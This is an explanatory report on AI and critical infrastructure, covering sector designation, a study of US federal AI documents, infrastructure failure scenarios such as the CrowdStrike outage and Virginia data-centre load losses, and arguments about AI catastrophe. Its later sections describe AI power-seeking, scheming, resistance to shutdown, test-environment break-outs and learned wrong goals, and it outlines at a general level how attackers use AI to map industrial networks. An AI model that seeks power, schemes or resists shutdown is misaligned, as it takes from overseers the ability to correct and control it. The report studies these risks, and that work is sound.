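There is also debate in the United States about whether the AI industry should be a separate critical infrastructure sector. It is not one of the country's 16 sectors, although the information technology and communications sectors already include many AI companies. A separate designation would normally give the industry a lead federal agency and a formal council where companies and officials share warnings, but it would not create safety rules for AI models.

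The main argument for designation is that many operators depend on the same few AI suppliers. A lead agency could ask what would stop working if a large model provider went offline for a week. No one is currently responsible for answering that question for the whole economy.

The argument against designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector is that the category is too broad. It could include a chip factory, a data centre, a model developer and a small firm that sells maintenance software, whose failures have little in common. Designation could also help companies seek subsidies or priority access to electricity without accepting new duties.

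There are precedents for more limited measures. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 without trying to define an AI sector. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across the existing sectors. Designation tends to change less than people expect. When the department designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, several states feared a federal takeover, but they mostly got more help and information.

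Britain's approach seems better for now. Data centres are physical sites with owners, so officials can list them and find out who depends on them. The case for a full AI sector will get stronger if operators become unable to do some of their work without AI. That may happen sooner in finance than in physical plant.

### Can anyone measure official attention?

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents about AI from a public archive to see which of 24 risks and 14 sectors each one covered. It then compared the results with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

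A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each document and scored it for every risk and sector. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a mention of a few sentences at most, and 3 meant "good coverage", a clear description of what someone must do. A document had to discuss the risk itself to score above 1. Describing a new oversight committee, for example, did not count as covering the risk that oversight might fail.

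Reading the documents by hand would have taken a very long time, so using a model was reasonable. But the check on its accuracy was thin, because the project compared several models with human experts on only six documents before choosing one and running it on the whole archive.

The study distinguishes breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a sector or risk, from depth, the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. A sector could appear in hundreds of documents but get only a passing sentence in each.

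| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57.3% | 68.6% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 24.9% | 39.4% |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 145 | 21.2% | 38.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 13.6% | 38.7% |

Federal officials write mostly about government. Experts thought public administration was less vulnerable than other sectors to most of the risks, yet it appears in more than four times as many documents as finance. Finance had the top vulnerability rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. When Hung and colleagues combined breadth and depth, they found the largest gaps between vulnerability and coverage in finance and health care.

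The table is less useful for power and water than it looks, because the study puts utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport. A document about delivery robots counts the same as one about the electricity grid.

In the collection, which ends in January 2026, American officials wrote much more about hackers attacking AI than about AI escaping human control. Nearly half of the documents, 332, mention security weaknesses in AI systems, though only 22 per cent of those cover the subject well. Just 38 mention AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, a risk close to loss of control. Only nine mention the risks of many AI systems interacting, and one of those covers them well.

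### Working out one gap

The study's "attention divergence" score is the experts' rating of how vulnerable a sector is to a risk, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. The experts' ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5, so the conversion subtracts 1 and divides by 4.

Finance has a vulnerability rating of 5 for fraud and scams, which converts to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. About 32 of the 160 documents that mention fraud and scams, or 20 per cent, also mention finance. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A score of zero would mean that attention to the sector matched its vulnerability rating, and a negative score would mean that attention exceeded it.

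Hung and colleagues accept that vulnerability and document counts are different kinds of quantity, and they use the scores only to rank sectors against each other. A score of 0.80 does not mean that 80 per cent of the necessary rules are missing. Finance could reach zero only if every document about fraud also mentioned finance, which nobody would want.

A second version of the score includes depth. It replaces the 20 per cent with the geometric mean of that share and an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the depth. The study does not list the depth for finance and fraud together, so this illustration uses finance's overall depth of 38.7 per cent. The adjusted depth is then about 0.45, the geometric mean of 0.20 and 0.45 is about 0.30, and the divergence falls to about 0.70. Finance still looks neglected, but slightly less so, because the documents that mention it are more thorough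 than their number would suggest.

To get one figure for a sector, the researchers square its 24 divergences, average the squares and take the square root. This gives more weight to large gaps. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so too much attention raises the score just as too little does. Losing the sign probably has little effect on the ranking, because most of the divergences are positive.

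No federal document mentioned one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems, and including it raises every sector's total. Without it, finance still has the largest gap on breadth, so the main result does not change.

The fraud figures may contain an error. The study's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. This is probably only a mistake in the table, but if the language model used the swapped definitions, the 20 per cent figure would apply to cyberattacks and weapons instead of fraud.

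A more basic problem is that the archive covers documents specifically about AI and mostly leaves out general laws. American banks and hospitals were heavily regulated long before AI, and many of those rules apply whatever software a bank or hospital uses. Finance may therefore have few AI documents because officials think the existing rules are enough. Hung and colleagues make this point themselves and present the gaps as places to investigate. The study also gives every document equal weight, so a major executive order counts the same as a section on research fellowships in a flood-warning bill.

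### Whether attention is growing

The study cannot show whether official attention has grown, because it combines documents from January 2020 to January 2026 into one total. It also includes proposals, so a bill that never passed counts as much as a law.

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, US federal agencies introduced 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023, and about twice as many agencies were involved. Mentions of AI in legislation across 75 countries rose by 21 per cent over the same period.

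The number of rules has grown, but the Stanford figures cover rules about AI of every kind, including some that encourage its use. They do not show infrastructure separately. The American figures also stop at the end of the Biden administration, before President Trump changed course.

A better count would sort the archive's documents by year, separate utilities from the overly broad sector they are grouped in, and distinguish laws from failed bills. The archive already records when each document last had major activity, so it contains most of the data needed for this count.

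## Scenarios in which AI makes infrastructure fail

Official warnings about AI and infrastructure usually describe an outcome, such as a blackout or a dry water main, without the steps that lead to it. Five mechanisms supply most of the missing steps: faster attacks, errors by AI that staff trust, suppliers that many operators share, failures that spread between sectors, and the growing dependence of AI and infrastructure on each other. Two events in July 2024 partly test these mechanisms because, although AI caused neither, both followed steps that appear in the AI scenarios.

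### From the office network to the plant

An attacker who wants to stop a pump usually starts by breaking into the office network, either with an employee's stolen password or through a flaw in a program that faces the internet. The attacker then maps that network to find a machine that also connects to the plant. After getting onto that machine, the attacker still has to work out what each unfamiliar device does before making a change that has a physical effect.

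AI mostly helps attackers with the middle stages of this route. Participants in Crichton and colleagues' workshop expected attackers to use AI to map complicated networks and hide their activity. A bigger change would come if AI could show attackers which systems or data flows to disrupt for the greatest effect, since working that out currently takes an engineer's knowledge.

A faster attack leaves defenders less time to act between the break-in and the damage, even if their defences are unchanged. If a utility reviews its network logs once a week, an intruder who needs a month to reach the plant has to get past about four reviews, while one who needs three days may face none.

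The evidence that this is happening comes largely from people who sell or promote industrial security. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who runs the industrial security company Dragos, warns that state-backed intruders are already mapping control loops, in which a controller uses a sensor's readings to operate a valve or switch. His warning is about the intruders' aims and doesn't depend on their using AI, but mapping is slow work that AI could speed up.

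*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, goes further. It claims that attackers who use AI are now going after industrial controllers too quickly for older defences to cope. Its evidence is a series of four roundtables, which brought together almost 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. Roundtables can show what practitioners worry about, but they can't measure how often such attacks happen or how much time AI saves, which requires controlled tests. In the Monterrey intrusion, AI found the server that linked the offices to the plant, but the attacker failed to get any further.

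### When the AI is wrong and nobody stops it

In one hypothetical scenario, a grid company uses a model to forecast demand and recommend how much spare generation to keep ready. The model has been right for two years, so the staff no longer check its figures against their own. One evening a heatwave, a damaged transmission line and a telephone outage coincide. Nothing like this combination appears in the model's training data. The model recommends too little spare generation, and the operator accepts the recommendation. When a generator then breaks down, there isn't enough spare power to replace its output.

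Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain why an error like this would tend to come at a bad time. Engineers design AI to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, such as normal variation in demand between hot days. A crisis that spreads from system to system can go well beyond what the model learned, so the operator may get the worst advice during the crisis, when good advice matters most.

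Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting what AI may do on its own. They describe four modes of human oversight and match them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. Their argument is conceptual, so it is a reason to expect AI to cause infrastructure failures but not evidence of how common those failures are.

Human oversight is also useful only if there is time for it. A reservoir empties over hours, so a technician who sees an odd recommendation can telephone the plant and overrule it. A fault on the electricity grid can be over in less than a tenth of a second, and people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. Engineers have left such decisions to automatic devices for decades, but using AI in those devices would make them harder to test. Engineers can check a fixed rule, such as opening a switch below a certain voltage,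 against every situation they can list. A trained model may do something unexpected in a situation that looks almost the same as one it handled correctly.

AI was rarely in such a position in 2024, when Crichton and colleagues found that its use in operational technology was still fairly limited, partly because operators feared errors. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists somewhat more ambitious uses: dashboards that supplement control systems, real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. A dashboard leaves a person in charge, at least formally, while managing load in real time comes much closer to giving AI control.

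Infrastructure operators have usually guarded against bad new equipment by planning purchases, testing the equipment and introducing it gradually. According to HSToday's trade-press commentary *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, competition and the promise of efficiency are now disrupting this practice. If so, operators will have less time to find out which unusual conditions cause a model to fail.

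### Many operators, one supplier

A common-mode failure could begin when a supplier used by several banks has a cloud outage or changes its model for the worse. A customer who can't pay through one bank may then find that the others are down too.

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (Financial Stability Board, October 2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. The board found that the market for specialised chips was the most concentrated. Some companies sell several layers together, so a bank that buys from two application makers for safety may find that both run on the same cloud.

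British financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers for AI has grown quickly. The FSB, citing surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that third parties implemented 33 per cent of the surveyed firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three largest cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

However, the FSB found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and appeared to make limited use of it in critical functions. At that stage, a supplier's failure would probably have interrupted drafting tools and customer chatbots before it interrupted payments. The FSB considered open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers, a partial remedy, although closed models were more widely used.

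Supervisors may be slow to notice if banks start using these models for critical work. The FSB (2025) described official monitoring as still at an early stage. Fewer than half of the 28 respondents to its survey of financial authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The FSB also found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether a bank could replace an AI supplier that failed.

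### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared weakness matters, known as the beta-factor model:

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Here p is the probability that any one system fails in a given period, n is the number of systems, and β is the share of failures that have a common cause and so affect every system together. The term βp is the probability of a shared failure. The rest of the formula is the probability that all the systems fail in the same period from separate causes.

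If three hospitals' record systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001. If a tenth of each system's failures instead come from a shared supplier and disable all three at once, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Three separate failures add only 0.009 cubed, which is less than a millionth, so the total is about 0.001, roughly a thousand times the figure for independent systems.

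These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Adding a fourth hospital with the same supplier would hardly reduce the risk of a joint failure, because βp does not depend on n, the number of hospitals. Each hospital's own risk stays at 1 in 100 whether or not it shares a supplier.

Sharing a supplier can still be sensible because, as the FSB acknowledges, well-resourced outside providers can make a bank more resilient. The formula can include that benefit. The last row below assumes a supplier that cuts each hospital's failures to a fifth but causes nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

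| Arrangement | Chance that a given hospital's system fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Better supplier, nine-tenths of failures shared | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 560 |

If three hospitals were choosing an AI supplier, each would be right to pick the most reliable one, because its own system would fail much less often. But if they all picked the same supplier and their systems failed together, patients couldn't go to another of the three, as they can when only one fails. The hospitals and the supplier would bear only part of the harm, so the decision can't safely be left to them alone.

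The formula simplifies by assuming that a common cause stops every system. Real shared faults usually miss some, as the largest recent example did.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file for Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of intruders. It was one of the small files that CrowdStrike regularly sends to help Falcon recognise new kinds of attack. On Windows machines Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* traces the fault partly to a mismatch in the number of input fields. A checking program should have rejected the file, but a flaw in that program let it through.

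CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and it withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then more than 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. Withdrawing the file did not fix them. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was in disarray. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

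Ordinary programming and testing mistakes caused the outage, not AI. It is still good evidence for the shared-supplier scenario, because one company's error stopped unrelated organisations on several continents within about an hour, through no fault of their own. Companies that host AI models can also change them for every customer at once.

If an update to a hosted AI model were faulty, the provider could restore the old version on its own servers, without anyone having to repair millions of machines. But a model that had become slightly worse would be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it would still produce plausible answers. Operators might act on those answers for weeks before anyone suspected the update.

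The outage did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, which don't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. An organisation with a mixture of operating systems would have kept some of its computers working.

### Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia

Nine days before the CrowdStrike outage, a large group of data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, investigated and described what happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

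At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic controls disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, for between 42 and 66 milliseconds each time. The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

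Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or other backup power. Many in the area also had a scheme that, typically after three dips within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres whose own equipment disconnected them. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts roughly 60 points of demand across 25 to 30 substations, the largest of which lost 85 megawatts. No single site was big enough to matter much to the grid, but Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares their combined size to that of a large nuclear power plant.

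A grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly drops, frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise far enough they can damage equipment or cause more disconnections. In this incident, frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but it was worried because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants but not of this much demand, and data centres were growing fast.

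No AI system decided to disconnect, and NERC does not say how much of the computing was for AI, so the event is evidence about AI's physical footprint more than its behaviour. It also shows how a failure can spread from one small broken part when everything else works. The line's controls and the data centres' counters all worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". He argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies this theory to AI and concludes that countries which prepare for recurring accidents could end up ahead of those that win the race to build the best systems. The Virginia incident supports the theory fairly well, and is a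 reason not to assume that safe components make a safe system.

### A larger repeat, and how far failures spread

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected after a single line fault. It was the largest such loss that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected when the line failed. That raised the voltage, which led others drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. These findings are preliminary, and the two figures add up to more than the total. PJM brought generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standards allow.

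Engineers disagree about the underlying cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, blames the 2024 event on poor coordination between the counters and the line's attempts to reconnect. Savalia's explanation is persuasive for 2024, but the 2026 event is harder to explain that way because most of the demand seems to have disconnected at the first fault, before there was anything to count. The data centres probably need both wider tolerances and better coordination.

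Both Virginia events stayed within electricity and computing. A cascade would reach other sectors only if the power stayed off long enough to exhaust their backup power. Mobile phone masts would run down their batteries, water pumps would stop once their generators ran out of fuel, and hospitals would then face the problems that Corman described. Each step takes hours or days, which gives people time to bring in fuel or repair the line.

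Advocates of tighter security expect AI to make wide cascades more likely. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) reports an argument by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation that one attack on AI suppliers could cascade across several industries. The CrowdStrike outage is weak evidence for this, because most of the damage came from a common-mode failure rather than a cascade. Operators can limit common-mode failures by using different suppliers, but they need reserves such as water tanks, batteries and fuel to cope with a cascade.

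### Dependence in both directions

AI needs electricity, cooling water and communications, and the companies that provide these are starting to use AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make this two-way dependence one of the main concerns of *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in December. They think AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications networks.

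A power grid and an AI model used to repair it could each prolong the other's failure. Suppose a storm cuts power to a region where the grid company relies on a hosted AI model to locate faults and plan repairs. The data centre that runs the model switches to generators, but the telephone network connecting it to the company fails. Without the model, the company restores power more slowly, and the longer outage uses up the data centre's fuel. The company then can't get the model back until the power returns.

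Only half of this loop occurred in Virginia. The data centres affected the grid, but they kept running on backup power, and neither NERC nor PJM reports that an operator lost an AI tool it needed. The loop would also break if the grid company could plan repairs without AI, as grid companies have always done.

Pendleton and colleagues doubt that such fallbacks will last. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is apt because each connection made sense at the time, and the combined risk became clear only after disconnecting had become impractical.

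Their claim that AI is already becoming essential is less certain. The FSB found little use of AI in critical financial functions only a year earlier, and a widely used tool is not necessarily essential. But their case for acting early does not depend on this claim, because keeping a manual procedure and the staff who know it costs a utility much less than rebuilding both after ten years.

They also contrast a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cause a blackout or a loss of water supply. This is fair for one model at one bank, but it understates the danger if many banks use the same model and it starts blocking genuine payments at all of them.

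### Manual operation, varied equipment and independent safety systems

Infrastructure is built to survive the failure of its parts. Staff can run many plants by hand, different operators use different equipment, and independent safety systems act when the main controls fail. These protections worked in 2024, when grid operators lowered the voltage in Virginia and computers without Windows kept running through the CrowdStrike outage. For AI to cause a long, widespread failure, all three protections would have to fail at the same time, and lasting social collapse would require even more. Many scenarios omit how the protections would fail together.

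The objection is strongest when a single well-run plant fails and weaker when many plants fail together, because manual operation depends on people. The treatment plant in Concord, for instance, has too few staff to run offline. It could perhaps borrow technicians from a neighbour in an ordinary emergency, and Crichton and colleagues recommend more mutual help of this kind, particularly for poorly funded operators. But in a common-mode failure, the neighbour would need its technicians too.

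Variety is declining in some places where it used to arise without planning. Savalia describes how data-centre companies copied standard electrical designs from one campus to the next, so that similar devices reacted to the same voltage dip at the same moment, even though no individual setting was wrong. Something similar could happen with AI if most operators choose the same model because it is the best available. Open-weight models make it easier to avoid depending on a supplier's servers, but copies of the same model would still share its mistakes.

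Independent safety systems remain the best of the three protections, as long as they really are independent. CrowdStrike's security program crashed the computers it was meant to protect. The data centres' counters protected their own buildings but harmed the grid. A mechanical valve of the kind Corman recommends has neither problem.

Regulators have begun to deal with the data centres, though slowly. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Those standards won't set the minimum dips that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. PJM doesn't expect that requirement until 2027. Texas moved faster, and its requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. Savalia warns that some existing data centres can't meet such requirements with their current equipment,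 and that some design changes will take years.

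## Scenarios in which AI harms civilisation

Societies have recovered from blackouts, epidemics and wars, so anyone who argues that AI could do lasting harm to civilisation has to explain why people couldn't recover this time. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. AI systems with goals that nobody intended could take power and keep it. Someone could use AI to kill on a vast scale. Institutions could stop depending on people and so stop serving them. Or a series of smaller shocks, including infrastructure failures, could weaken societies until they couldn't withstand another.

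These scenarios don't all end in extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people in the AI industry use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others also use it for the collapse of civilisation.

### Losing control: Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the loss-of-control argument step by step. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion.

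Power is useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal differs from what its designers intended may therefore have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, and to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Carlsmith contrasts such a system, which would work against the people trying to contain it, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

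He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
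| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

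In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 0.05, or 5 per cent.

The difficulty premise holds that a reliably safe system would be much harder to build than a risky one that is still tempting to release. For example, a company might have to choose between releasing a profitable system now, after it has passed the usual tests, and spending years making one that is reliably safe. Carlsmith gave the premise only a 40 per cent probability, partly because training might remove most power-seeking tendencies and ordinary testing should expose many of the rest.

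He was also cautious about disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power. Governments would have strong reasons to act after a disaster of that size, and he thought they might succeed.

### How much the answer moves

Because the total is a product of the probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the total. Raising the difficulty premise from 40 to 80 per cent brings the total to 10.3 per cent, while lowering the premise to 10 per cent brings the total to 1.3 per cent.

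Treating the possibility and incentives premises as certain, and leaving the other premises unchanged, gives 9.9 per cent. This adjustment is the most relevant one in 2026 because 80 per cent for the incentives premise now looks low. Companies sell AI agents widely enough that six security agencies have published advice on them.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Before that, his low and high guesses for the premises had produced totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate had moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

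Reviewers who worked through the same premises disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, put it at 65 per cent. They gave almost the same figures for the possibility and catastrophe premises, but differed by a factor of 750 on difficulty and 190 on disempowerment. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether AI will be hard to make safe and whether people could contain a failure.

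Chains of premises like this can make a risk look too small. Few people like to say they are 99 per cent sure of anything, so each extra premise tends to pull the total down. Ten premises at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent. People may also fail to take into account that later premises would often be more likely if the earlier ones came true. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if a developer releases a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith thought this last problem might add a percentage point or two. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks 5 per cent is much too low.

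The estimate also depends on how the question is worded. If survival required six things to go right, and each was 90 per cent likely, the chance of survival would be only 53 per cent. Caution about assigning high probabilities makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version, but with this wording it would make catastrophe look almost as likely as survival.

A chain of steps can also make a risk look too large. A short chain may leave out necessary steps, such as every major government failing to shut down the systems in time, and a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. Carlsmith acknowledged that his picture was "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

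He checked his result with a three-premise version of the argument, which again gave about 5 per cent (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). This is weak confirmation because, as he admitted, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The argument is much more useful for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

### Would AI want that much power?

The most developed philosophical objection to the loss-of-control argument concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and so pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also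 cares about other people and the law.

The catastrophic scenario also requires AI systems to want so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Showing that a system is slightly misaligned, meaning that its goals differ slightly from what people want, doesn't establish this. For example, a system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

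Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal. Developers rewarded one system for the height of a red Lego brick's bottom face, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to turn the red brick upside down. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests as intended. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

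That test is less reassuring than it seems, because a system can know that something is wrong and still do it. In 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 listed cases of resistance to shutdown and break-outs, which involved more capable systems than the brick-stacker. But breaking out of a test environment for a better score is still far from being willing to disempower humanity, so the cases also illustrate Thorstad's distinction.

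Carlsmith's argument requires only that some AI systems seek power in harmful ways and that the harm adds up. It doesn't require a wide range of AI systems to want world domination. Carlsmith compares this with the position of chimpanzees, whose fate humans control although no single person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems could likewise leave people powerless while competing with one another.

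Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines power roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. It aims to show that, under most possible reward functions (the rules that score an AI's behaviour), an agent does better by keeping its options open. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown, which removes most of its options. Thorstad argues that these theorems fail to establish a catastrophic degree of power-seeking. A person, for example, can like having options without wanting permanent control over everyone else.

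A related dispute concerns "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. One argument holds that scheming is likely because a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas an honest system's goals are more constrained. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes at length, reject this counting argument. They have a good point, because the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to which ones training favours. For example, there are far more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than to succeed on both, yet trained models often do well on new examples. But refuting this argument doesn't rule out scheming, which might still arise if training rewarded a system for concealing bad behaviour.

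Thorstad has shown that several well-known arguments are weaker than their supporters suppose. That is a reason to lower an estimate like Carlsmith's but not to ignore the risk, because Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion, not that powerful AI would be safe.

### Deliberate mass harm and RAND's extinction study

Someone who wants to cause mass death could use AI to do so, whether or not AI systems themselves seek power. For this to happen, AI must give the attacker an ability they lacked. The attacker must then obtain materials, make a weapon and spread or launch it, and public defences must fail to stop them.

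AI could help most with the design stage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites work by the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether its technology could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. However, people with good instructions can still fail at the physical steps of making a weapon. The UN panel could not establish how large the biological risk is.

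*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by the American research institute RAND, examines the most extreme danger, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and considered whether AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

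Nuclear weapons were judged unable to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, there would be too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and people are too numerous and widely scattered for the blasts to kill them all.

The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

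Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although its authors weren't clear what AI would contribute.

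According to Scientific American, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

An attempt to cause extinction would fail if any of the four capabilities were missing. Vermeer therefore concludes that extinction could not happen by accident, though he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

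The study is more reassuring about extinction than about civilisation. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and the survivors might have no working state, banking system or electricity grid for generations. Lasting harm to civilisation also requires less of an attacker than extinction does. A human can provide the objective. Nobody has to hunt down isolated survivors, so the AI system would not need to keep working after society collapsed.

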